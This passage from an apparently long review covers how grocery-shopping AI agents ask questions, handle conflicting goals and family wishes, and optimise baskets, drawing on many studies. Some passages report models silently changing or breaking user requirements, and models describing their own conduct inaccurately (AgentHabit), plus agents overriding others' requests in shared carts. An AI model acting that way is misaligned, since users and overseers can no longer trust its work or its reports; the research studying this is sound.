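The chocolate question gives more information, but the nut question may still be better, because bits don't measure how bad a mistake is. With the scores used earlier, the wrong cereal is 5 points worse than the right one, so knowing about chocolate can't be worth more than 5 points. Suppose one of the four remaining cereals contains nuts, the agent picks at random, and one family in twenty has a nut allergy. An allergic reaction loses 1,000 points, so the expected loss is 1/4 × 1/20 × 1,000, or 12.5 points, and the nut question removes it. The agent could also avoid this risk by picking a nut-free cereal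 without asking, but the answer would help it with the granola, the biscuits and the Saturday cake too.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers might reveal a lot about them, but only asking when they need to arrive can decide between the flights. The researchers therefore judge a question by its value of information, meaning how much it improves the agent's result, rather than by how much it reveals about the traveler. They estimate this value by running the agent several times from the same point, with and without the question. The agent may still ask its own questions in the runs without it, so the question gets credit only for what it adds. The value also depends on the agent's skill, because even a very informative question has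 no value if the agent ignores the answer.

### Training a model to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to ask the user a question only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the goal and improve the agent's next tool calls. After each tool call the agent makes, a separate small model, the clarifier, reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. If the household's agent gets an error when booking a delivery because it hasn't chosen a day, the clarifier should ask the user which day they want.

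Calculating the expected information gain over every possible goal and reply would take far too long, so the researchers used a substitute. During training, the clarifier asks a question, a simulated user replies, and the model estimates how probable the user's true goal is with and without that exchange:

reward = log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

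Both terms are averages over the words of the goal. The clarifier scores zero if it asks nothing, and a question scores above zero only if the reply makes the true goal more probable. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because rewarding vague questions with details would have trained the clarifier to ask them.

The researchers tested the clarifier on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with five different agents. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to about 27%, a modest improvement of roughly two or three tasks per agent in each setting. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate.

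One of the five agents, Qwen3-8B, solved 15.4% of tasks without asking questions, 17.8% with the clarifier and 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start. The clarifier therefore gave this agent nearly all the benefit of knowing the full intent, and most of its remaining failures had other causes. As the limit on questions increased, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or fell.

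When training rewarded questions that another language model rated highly, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell to 13.2%, lower than with no questions at all. The information reward averages over every word of the goal, so "no tree nuts" would count for little in a long description of a week's shopping. Training with it also requires knowing the user's true goal, which a store doesn't know for real orders.

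Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a similar reward but calculate it with a frozen copy of the model, so the scoring doesn't change as the clarifier trains. They add a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. On questions about financial tables, their model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. With prompting alone, the same base model asked about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

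### When the shopper has no answer

In all of this training, the simulated user knows exactly what they want. *Beyond expert users*, a paper by Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin at Stanford, argues that real shoppers often don't. Somebody buying their first hiking boots can give a size and a price, but can't answer a question about tread depth if they don't know it matters. They have to form the preference first, and the agent can help.

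Their model of this process, COPREF, gives each shopper a set of preferences that starts small and grows during the conversation. It borrows three categories from economics, where researchers since the 1970s have sorted product features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them:

| Kind of feature | What the shopper needs | What the agent should do | In the household's order |
|---|---|---|---|
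| Search | Nothing more | Ask a question | The allergy; the delivery day |
| Experience | To see or compare real products | Show examples | Something nice for Saturday |
| Credence | Knowledge they don't have | Explain | Which changes would make the basket healthier |

The researchers checked these ideas with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person saw questions about ten features, such as neckline and material, and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly, and 44% used all three options. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't work from a fixed list.

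The study is small, and the buttons for requesting help may have encouraged people to use them. Everyone received the kind of help they asked for, so the results don't show whether examples would have failed where an explanation worked. They do show that people can't always answer a plain question, even about something as familiar as a sweater.

### COSHOP

COSHOP, a test built by the same researchers, simulates shoppers who behave as COPREF describes. Each shopper wants one particular item from a catalog of at least 26,000 clothes, movies or books. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalog and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The main score, team accuracy, is the percentage of shoppers who pick the right item. An agent can fail because it didn't find the item, or because the shopper hadn't learned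 enough to recognize it.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the shopper's full preferences from the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to learn them through conversation, team accuracy was 27.6%. No model scored above 56% in any category:

| Model | Clothes | Movies | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
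| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 |

GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the best average. It typically used all five turns, showed the most examples and helped shoppers form the most preferences. GPT-5.2 often ended the conversation early, after two turns in 37% of cases, and searched on its own. None of the models typically explained technical features, although their instructions summarized the theory.

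The agents' examples often repeated features the shopper had already mentioned, so the shopper learned little from them. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its average team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

To isolate the effect of unformed preferences, the study included a version in which shoppers could answer any question. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% in that version and 27.7% in the normal one. This gap probably overstates the effect. The study sorted features by how often they appeared in a shopper's past purchases, not by whether the shopper could answer a question about them. An author's name therefore counted as a credence feature for all 100 book shoppers, although most readers can name an author they like without an explanation. The scoring is also strict, since a real shopper might be happy with any of several similar sweaters.

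COPREF makes two simplifications that have the opposite effect. Its shoppers form a preference after a single suitable question, example or explanation, and they never forget it or change their minds. Real people may need several examples, and they may decide they want cake and later prefer ice cream.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from writing and drawing tasks. They trained models with simulated users who begin with a vague wish and recognize what they want when the model shows them something close. Before training, the researchers tried simply telling two models to help users discover their goals. One responded mainly with questions the users couldn't answer and did worse, while the other offered concrete options and did better. The design of the simulated users made this result almost inevitable, but 75 people who tried the trained model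 on writing tasks were also more satisfied and finished faster.

### When the shopper does know

The parent already knows much of what the household's agent needs to know. They can say that a child has an allergy or that Thursday evening suits the family without first seeing examples. For facts like these, a direct question takes little effort and works well.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested direct questions on 76 people who had a clear goal. Each person looked at a picture and wrote a request for an image generator to recreate it. An assistant then asked about missing details until the person chose to stop. The researchers compared an ordinary small model with a copy they had trained to recover as many missing details as possible.

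With the trained assistant, people produced closer matches after answering fewer questions, an average of 2.81 instead of 4.90, and each round took 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions were about 21 words longer, and fewer were yes-or-no questions. People read and wrote more in total, 267 words compared with 195. The participants could look at the picture throughout, and the researchers note that they didn't test people whose preferences were uncertain or changing.

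In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a software agent handled vague requests much better when it was trained to ask questions. It scored 64.5 for finding the right parts of the code, compared with 44.1 for an agent trained without the option to ask. The training also lightly penalized questions that the user could only answer with "I don't know", and gave a penalty five times as large to questions that the user had to look something up to answer. A grocery agent makes the second kind of mistake if it asks how much sugar is in the family's usual yogurt, since it can read the product page itself.

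Agents don't necessarily ask good questions, even when the user knows all the answers. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on travel planning. The simulated traveler knows every preference from the start but reveals them only gradually and indirectly. For example, a traveler who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. The table shows results for four of the eleven models when they could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel.

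| Model | Preferences learned by asking (%) | Questions that hit a real preference (%) | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.3 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 27.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.9 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 23.6 | 21.0 |

About three-quarters of the questions failed because they were too vague or off topic. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models repeated themselves or drifted. Claude 4 Sonnet learned the most but didn't have the highest score, which suggests it made poor use of some of what it learned.

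These models are old, and training can improve this skill a lot. On another travel test, Huang and colleagues' method beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points, using a model with only 4 billion parameters.

### Open questions, options and defaults

The wording of a question should depend on what the parent is likely to know. The prices below are invented.

| Form | Good for | Example | Main risk |
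|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Facts that the parent knows | "Does anyone have a food allergy?" | The parent may not have an answer |
| Two or three priced options | Wishes that become clear by comparing | "A lemon cake for $9 or ice cream for $6?" | The best choice may be missing |
| Stated default | Small choices that are easy to undo | "I'll get your usual milk unless you want a change." | Silence looks like agreement |

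Two studies, neither about shopping, offer some evidence that options make questions easier to answer. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 people answered questions used to determine what they wanted a program to do. They answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than questions where they had to supply the correct output for an example, and took about as long. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025), 50 people played clients of a design company. They gave clearer answers when choosing from a list than when writing free text, but rated the tool as less dependable.

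For the Saturday treat, the agent should offer different kinds of treat. If it offers three cakes, the parent can choose a cake, but the agent won't learn that they'd rather have a special dinner. It should list prices so the parent can see how much of the $150 each option would use. It should also leave room for another answer, because a parent who hasn't decided may take whatever is on the list. Choosing what goes on the list therefore gives the agent a lot of influence over what the family buys, and a store could use that influence to push expensive products.

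Options can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a restaurant. Half of them first answered two questions, each with two options that had a benefit and a downside. The assistant then made a recommendation, which broke one of the requirements on the screen in two out of three cases.

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied than people who had not been asked anything, and they spent 55 seconds reading the recommendation instead of 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% when the fault was in something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in something else. In one case, a shopper had chosen to install a smart lock themselves, and the assistant recommended one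 that suited this choice but would arrive a week too late.

The same thing could easily happen with granola. The agent asks whether the family wants it crunchy or soft, the parent picks crunchy, and the agent finds a crunchy granola with almonds. The parent approves the cart after seeing that the agent followed their choice. Asking about a product therefore makes it more important for the agent to check the ingredients itself.

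Defaults carry a similar risk. A default brand of milk is fine, since the parent can live with the wrong one. But "I'll assume nobody has an allergy unless you tell me" is dangerous, because if the parent overlooks the message, the assistant will proceed as if they had confirmed it.

### One message instead of many

An assistant can ask several questions in one message so that it interrupts the parent only once, but the list still has to be short. In the image study, people chose to stop after answering a median of three questions, while GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine in COSHOP.

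Questions sent in a batch can't build on each other's answers. The agent can partly get around this by asking for details up front, as in "Does anyone have an allergy, and to what?" Questions that depend on what the store has in stock can wait for a second message.

Some questions are a waste in any format. In COSHOP, a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm things they had already made clear. One shopper wanted a film with a strong female lead and mild action, and the model asked how strict each of these wishes was. A grocery agent with the same habit might write:

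"Is 'healthier' a hard requirement or a strong preference? How strict is the $150? What kind of something nice do you have in mind?"

The parent has already written "around $150", and may not know what they want for Saturday. None of the questions would bring up the allergy, the vegetarian adult or Thursday evening. If the profile and last week's order don't contain these facts either, a better message would be:

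"Does anyone have a food allergy or a special diet? When should the delivery come? For Saturday, would you like a lemon cake ($9), ice cream ($6), ingredients for a vegetable lasagna ($14) or something else? Most of the sugar in last week's order came from cereal and juice, so I'll look for versions with less sugar unless you'd rather change something else."

In this version, the agent asks directly about what the parent knows and offers examples for what they may not have decided. It also explains where last week's sugar came from, so the parent can judge whether the proposed change is what they meant by "healthier". The agent should make sure all the Saturday options are free of nuts and meat, since it doesn't yet know who will be eating them.

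The parent might reply only "cake please, and no nuts". The agent can't tell from this whether anyone has an allergy, but it can keep nuts out of the whole order. It has to ask again about diets and the delivery time, because the parent may have missed those questions.

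## When goals or household members conflict

A parent can answer every question clearly and still have conflicting goals. They may want food that is cheap, healthy and quick to cook, but fresh vegetables take time to chop and ready-chopped ones cost more. The agent has to work out how much of one goal the parent would give up for another. The rest of the family may want something else, so the agent also has to decide whose wishes count.

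### Cheap, healthy and quick to cook

If one basket costs more than another, is less healthy and takes longer to cook, the agent can discard it without knowing what the parent cares about most. Decision theorists call such an option dominated.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* sets out the standard way to compare the remaining options, called multi-attribute utility theory. The simplest version is to score each option on each aim, multiply each score by that aim's weight and add up the results. The three invented baskets below take equally long to cook, so only cost and health matter. The two weights add up to 1, and a higher cost score means a cheaper basket.

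| Basket | Cost score | Health score | Total if cost weighs 0.1 | Total if cost weighs 0.5 | Total if cost weighs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If w is the weight on cost, A scores 0.4 + 0.5w and B scores 0.9 − 0.5w. B scores highest when w is below 0.4, A when it is above 0.6, and C in between. An agent that estimates w at 0.65 when the parent's actual weight is 0.35 will buy A, the cheap basket, when the parent wanted B, the healthy one.

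A weight also means little without the range it applies to. If the baskets cost between $145 and $155, cost deserves a small weight, because the most expensive basket costs only $10 more than the cheapest. If they cost between $120 and $220, it deserves a much larger one. Asking "Would you pay $12 more for fresh vegetables instead of ready meals?" is therefore better than asking "How important is cost to you?", because it specifies both sides of the trade.

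Adding up scores assumes that the trade-off between two aims doesn't depend on a third. A parent might pay $10 more for healthier dinners that take 20 minutes, but nothing extra for healthier dinners that take an hour, because nobody would cook them on a weekday. A plain weighted sum can't represent that preference. It can also miss a reasonable compromise. If C scored 0.6 on both aims, A or B would have a higher total whatever the weights, even though C is better than each of them on one aim.

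A strict priority order needs no weights. The agent compares baskets on the most important aim and uses the next one only to break ties. This is easy to explain, but an agent that puts cost first will choose a much less healthy basket even if it saves only one cent. Adding a threshold helps because the agent could treat any total up to $155 as good enough and then pick the healthiest basket among those.

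Priority orders work well for deciding between different kinds of instruction. Yang and colleagues' rules for agents in *RealWorldShop* always enforce hard constraints and put the shopper's requests in the current session above their long-term preferences. Under these rules, a request for "healthier than last week" would outrank the family's habit of buying sweet cereal.

### Choosing when the weights are uncertain

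An agent rarely knows a parent's exact weights. One way to choose anyway is to limit how badly the choice could turn out. The regret of a basket is the gap between its score and the score of the best basket, given the parent's true weights. For each basket x, the agent finds the largest gap across all the weights that are still possible:

maximum regret(x) = max over w of [best score at w − score of x at w]

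The agent then picks the basket with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. Suppose the weight on cost could be anything from 0 to 1. If the parent cares only about health, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.9, so A's regret is 0.5. B has the same regret if the parent cares only about cost. C is never more than 0.2 below the best basket, so the agent picks C.

The rule can also guide what the agent asks. *UCP-Networks*, a 2001 paper by Craig Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Ronen Brafman, describes choosing questions one at a time to reduce minimax regret. Each answer rules out some weights, and the agent recalculates the regret. If the agent asks the parent to compare A with B and they prefer A, the weight on cost must be at least 0.5. A's maximum regret falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because only C can still beat it, and only narrowly. The agent can then buy A without asking anything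 else. A preference for B would be just as informative. Asking the parent to compare A with C could help less. If they preferred C, the weight on cost could still be anything up to 0.6, and even the safest choice, B, would have a maximum regret of 0.1.

Minimax regret can be too cautious because it ignores how likely each weight is. Suppose past orders suggest a 90% chance that the parent's weight on cost is 0.8 and a 10% chance that it is 0.2. A then scores 0.77 on average and C scores 0.70. Minimax regret still picks C, and would even if the lower weight had a one in a thousand chance. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman call the rule reasonable when no probabilities are available. That might describe a family's first order, but after a year of orders the agent can estimate some probabilities and should use them for ordinary choices.

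### When the list costs too much

Sometimes no basket can meet the whole request. Suppose a parent asks the assistant to spend "around $150", but the healthiest sensible list for the household, including a cake for Saturday, costs $170 with delivery.

*ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of basket shopping with coupons, treats "around" as a target range and a cap as only an upper limit. By that reading, a $110 basket also misses the request, so the agent shouldn't cut everything it can.

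It could drop a few items without asking, to reach $150. This keeps the order close to the budget and spares the parent a message, which is reasonable if the dropped item is a third bag of snacks. But the parent may not find out until Thursday evening that there is no fruit, and the assistant may have chosen what to drop arbitrarily. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes a browser agent that had to buy one piece of furniture in each category with a $1,000 budget. It picked items one by one until it went over the budget and then stopped, leaving some categories empty even though cheaper items would have fit. A grocery agent that worked the same way would favor whatever it happened to search for first.

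Overspending can be defended because the family gets everything it needs, "around" allows some leeway, and a parent who reviews the cart can still remove things. It is much harder to defend when the agent pays by itself, since the parent never agreed to the extra $20.

Reporting the conflict costs an interruption but leaves the decision with the parent. The message should offer complete alternatives with prices:

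"Everything on the list comes to $170 with delivery. Frozen berries and store-brand cheese would bring it down to $156. Skipping the Saturday cake as well would bring it to $147. Which would you like?"

The agent should first try swaps that the family would barely notice, since the parent won't want a message about $4. If the agent does have to ask and gets no reply before the store's deadline, the $156 basket is a sensible fallback because it keeps the cake and stays close to the target. The agent can then list the changes it made.

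To suggest good alternatives, the agent has to know which requirements clash. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes a travel planner that finds these clashes with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. If they can't, the solver identifies the conflicting constraints for a language model, which can gather more information or suggest changing a constraint. For the household, the conflicting constraints would be the spending target, the healthier food and the cake, so dropping the nut-free requirement wouldn't resolve the conflict, even if the agent were free to suggest it.

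### What agents do when requirements clash

In 2025, models were good at spotting contradictions but often didn't mention them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory requirements to 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as writing emails and plans. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an average F1 score of 87% when asked whether an instruction contained a conflict. When asked to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, it mentioned the problem only 45% of the time. GPT-4o went ahead without comment in 97.5% of cases.

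The models were also more likely to follow whichever of two conflicting requirements came later. A household assistant with this tendency would be more likely to favor "something nice for Saturday" over "around $150" just because the parent typed the Saturday request last.

Telling the models to look for conflicts and ask about them led them to question most instructions that had a conflict, but also some that had none. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions with one conflict and 40% of those with none. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 84% and 22%.

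*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed newer models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. When the user's requirements couldn't all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Google's models especially, but also Qwen models, more often changed or broke a requirement without making that clear. Claude Opus 5 explained the conflict and offered an alternative about 75% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 70% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 17%. A language model classified the behavior, and its labels matched the majority human label in 84% of the cases the researchers checked.

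The researchers also asked 14 of the models what they usually do in this situation. Each model answered ten times, and every time it said that it explains the conflict and offers an alternative. On average, they actually did so 42.8% of the time. A store that wants to know how its assistant handles an impossible budget therefore has to test it with one rather than ask it.

### Whose instruction counts

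One adult typed the household's message, but the other may be paying, and all four people will eat the food. Each of these roles gives a person a claim to have their preferences considered.

The person who pays can reasonably set the total, since they bear the cost of overspending. The person who asked is responsible for the shopping, knows what the family needs this week and is available to answer questions. Handing over the shopping would be pointless if the agent had to get everyone's approval for every item. But the people affected have to live with the result, and some of them never speak to the agent. The child with the allergy neither pays nor gives instructions, but the agent should still not follow anyone else's instruction that would put tree nuts in that child's food.

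*Harness-MU* (2026), a system for agents with several users, settles conflicts with a fixed ranking. The agent follows the highest-ranked person and serves the others only when their requests are compatible with that person's. This makes the agent predictable, and it makes sense when one person is in charge. In a family, however, a top-ranked adult could ask for chicken in every dinner, and the agent would disregard the vegetarian's request for something else.

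In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed hierarchy in their tests but warn against treating it as a recommendation. They argue that authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. For a household, that suggests giving different people authority over different decisions. The payer could control the total, whoever will be home could choose the delivery time, and each adult could decide what they won't eat, while a parent decides for the children.

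Agents carry out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflict, even when the agents are told how the users rank. In simulated offices, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% when requests agreed to 87% when they conflicted. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, fell from 86% to 62%. Families rarely give an assistant such a ranking, so it would also have to work out who should decide.

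One person's preference can also become a rule that nobody else agreed to. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of families with smart homes, describes a husband who sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning. She thought the assistant was broken. The same could happen with a repeating grocery order if one adult tells the agent to stop buying sweet cereal and the children notice only that it no longer arrives. They should be able to find out that someone set a rule and object to it.

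### Combining the family's wishes

Suppose the household wants a special dinner on Saturday instead of a cake, and everyone rates three options from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented.

| Dinner | Vegetarian adult | Other adult | Child with allergy | Other child | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetable lasagna | 8 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 1,792 |
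| Bean tacos | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 1,296 |

If the assistant adds up the ratings, it picks the chicken. If it chooses the dish whose lowest rating is highest, a rule known as least misery, it picks the tacos. If it multiplies the ratings, which economists call maximizing Nash welfare, it picks the lasagna. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) lists several more rules, such as counting how many people rate an option above a threshold.

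The best argument for adding up scores is that it accounts for how strongly everyone feels, so one person's mild dislike can't block a meal that three others love. Least misery can let one picky eater decide every dinner. But a sum makes sense only if a 9 means the same for everyone. Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) tested this in *FairFRESH* by dividing foods among members of simulated households. When they doubled one person's scores, adding up changed 35% of the assignments and left that person 16% better off. When they halved that person's scores instead, a rule that favored the worst-off person changed 41% of the assignments and left that person 13% better off.

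Someone could therefore gain by exaggerating, and the same bias can arise by accident if the agent has more data about one adult and so gives that person more confident scores. Multiplying avoids most of this problem, because doubling one person's scores doubles the product for every option and leaves the order unchanged. In the simulations, the multiplying rule changed at most 1.5% of the assignments. The researchers formed these households by grouping unrelated people from a US health survey, so the results show how the rules behave but don't measure how satisfied real families would be.

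Taking turns suits disagreements that come up every week. If one child rates pizza 9 and curry 3, and the other rates them the opposite way, serving the same dish every Saturday leaves one child at 3. Alternating gives both an average of 6. Sathvik and colleagues prove that the best rotation is never worse for the least happy person than the best fixed meal. In their simulation, it made that person 38% better off. Turns also work for things people don't share, such as snacks. When each person picked a favorite in turn, the recommendations matched what people ate about as well as the multiplying rule's did, and the result was slightly more equal. This method needs only a favorite from each person, which a young child can give, but it ignores how much anyone cares about a particular choice.

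Household members should be able to veto a meal for reasons of health or belief. The agent treats a veto as a hard constraint, so it rules out the chicken as a shared dinner before comparing ratings, even though the chicken has the highest total rating. Vetoes shouldn't extend to tastes, because if all four people could block whatever they disliked, the agent might have no dinner left to choose.

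The timing of the veto also matters. In one *FairFRESH* test, the system divided the food first and then deleted anything that broke a dietary rule. Members with diabetes or high blood pressure received an average of 17.8 items instead of 20. A grocery agent that deletes almond granola at the last moment could leave the allergic child without a breakfast. The agent should choose that child's food from nut-free products from the start.

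Going back to the group takes the most time, but people can change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. *Choosing Together* (2026), a study of older adults with cognitive impairment choosing kitchen features with their care partners, recommends letting both people give their views at the same time and recording any disagreement instead of averaging their views. Some pairs made the same choice for different or even conflicting reasons. Two parents might likewise agree to buy less cereal, one because of the sugar and the other because of the price. Their agreement would end when a sugary brand went on sale, and an agent that had recorded only "less cereal" would have no record of why.

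In an ordinary week, the agent could apply household members' vetoes, let them take turns choosing recurring treats, and consult them only when a choice is expensive or keeps causing complaints.

### Who picks the rule

The agent shouldn't always choose among these rules by itself. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, adding up the ratings favored one option and least misery favored another. When nobody said who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93–98% of cases. When the users kept that choice for themselves, the models made a recommendation only once in 3,600 cases. They almost always explained which option each rule favored and asked which rule the users wanted.

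When users left the choice to the model, it always gave an answer, but the answer depended on the model. With randomly generated ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total rating 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude Sonnet 5. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. In a separate check, repeating the same prompt changed the selected option in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. A family that never picks a rule could therefore get lasagna or tacos depending on which assistant it uses, and asking the same assistant again could change the answer.

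The test involved only two people with explicit numerical ratings, which families don't normally provide. Still, it suggests that a family could easily resolve such conflicts by choosing a rule once, such as taking turns on Saturdays, and having the agent apply it from then on.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Each adult might instead have their own assistant, with both assistants editing the same cart. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that served everyone. The tests included group food orders with a spending cap, restaurant reservations and trip bookings for 4, 8 or 16 people. In each of the 25 scenarios, one person made a specific request, and the researchers checked whether the final order or booking met it. In one food order, an office worker with celiac disease wanted two gluten-free side dishes so that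 more of the $92 budget would be left for his colleagues.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 88% | 75% |
| One agent each, with messages | 44% | 37% |
| One agent each, with messages and house rules | 58% | 61% |

The house rules required agents to consult everyone before ordering and to get permission before removing another person's items. The rules helped, but agents still made changes that went against the request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs.

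Much of the problem seems to be that agents checked out too early. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed runs, but had read it before checkout in only 47–67%. Agents honored the request in 56–68% of runs when they had read it and in 19–36% when they hadn't. The researchers then reran failed orders with a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

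Separate agents can do well with the right instructions. In a simulated clinic where each patient had their own agent, extra instructions raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate from 71% to 95%. A single agent without those instructions reached 84%. The food tests also measured only whether one person's request was preserved, not which arrangement produced the better meal overall.

A single agent with a separate record for each person looks like the better choice for the household, since the family has one cart and one budget. If both adults have their own assistants, the store should at least block checkout while either assistant has unread messages.

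A shared agent creates a privacy problem because it sees everyone's notes. In the office tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting private information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. In a household, a family member might have to avoid grapefruit because of a medicine they would rather not discuss. The agent can leave grapefruit out of the cart without giving the reason in a note that everyone can read.

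## Planning the whole basket

An agent that knows what the family wants and whose wishes come first still has to put together a basket. Choosing the best product for each item on the list doesn't guarantee the best basket, because the items share a budget, a store and a delivery.

Quantities link the items too. One bag of carrots can cover Monday's soup and Wednesday's stew, so the agent can't tell how many bags to buy until it has chosen both dinners. Delivery times can also determine which store to use, since low prices elsewhere don't help if only one store can deliver on Thursday evening. *ShoppingBench* includes errands in which every product must come from one store. On these, an agent that looks for the cheapest seller of each product separately may end up with five sellers, which for groceries would mean five delivery fees.

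### A dearer pack that lowers the bill

Special offers can make the best choice for one item depend on the rest of the basket, which is easy to miss. Suppose the cheapest acceptable version of every item on a household's list comes to $142, including $7 for a 250 g pack of coffee. The same coffee also comes in a 750 g pack for $18, and the store takes $20 off orders above $150. Choosing the larger pack raises the total to $153, and the discount then lowers it to $133.

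| Order | Subtotal | Discount | Household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest version of every item | $142 | $0 | $142 |
| The same order with the large coffee | $153 | $20 | $133 |
| Large coffee and $9 of extra fruit | $162 | $20 | $142 |

The larger pack costs $11 more but lowers the bill by $9. The family could add some fruit and still pay no more than they would for the cheapest order.

The choice between the first two orders is a small optimization problem. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the agent buys version j of item i and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢⱼ be the price of that version. Let y be 1 if the offer applies and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then has to:

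minimize S − 20y, where S = Σ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to:

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every item i (buy exactly one version of each item)
- S ≥ 150.01y (the discount requires a subtotal above $150)
- S − 20y ≤ B (stay within the budget)

B is the most the household will pay. "Around $150" doesn't specify it exactly, but a survey of 35 people for *ComboShoppingBench* gives a rough range. When asked which totals they would still accept as "about" a given amount, their median limits were 17% below and 13% above it, or roughly $125 to $170 for this order.

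Before solving the problem, the agent removes every product with tree nuts from the options. It also requires enough vegetarian dinners and a Thursday evening slot. Without the offer (y = 0), the best order costs $142. With the offer (y = 1), the agent looks for the cheapest order with a subtotal above $150. If switching to the large coffee is the cheapest way to pass $150, that order has a subtotal of $153 and costs $133 after the discount.

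An agent that works through the list line by line will probably miss this. Suppose it reaches coffee with $45 in the cart. The order is still far from $150, so the agent takes the cheaper pack, at $7. It chooses the same way for every item and finishes at $142, although no single choice looks like a mistake.

Looking for a better swap at the end would be enough here, but it can fail if the order needs two swaps. If the store had no large coffee, the agent might pass $150 only by choosing a better cheese and a better bread for $5 more each. The first swap would raise the bill to $147, so an agent that keeps only swaps that save money would undo it. Both swaps together would raise the subtotal to $152 and lower the bill to $132.

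Delivery fees often work in a similar way. In *ComboShoppingBench*, a local store charges for delivery unless the subtotal reaches a threshold, so the problem needs another yes-or-no variable. If the household's store charged $6 for delivery on orders under $145, the basket with the lowest subtotal would cost $148, while the one with the large coffee would still cost $133.

The terms of an offer can also change the answer. Under the benchmark's rules, fixed discounts come off first and percentage discounts second. With 20 yuan off and then 10% off, a 150-yuan order costs 117 yuan before delivery. In the opposite order, it would cost 115 yuan. Some coupons cover only certain products, and only those products count towards the coupon's threshold. If the household's offer excluded coffee, the larger pack would add $11 to the bill.

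### Pack sizes the agent never looks up

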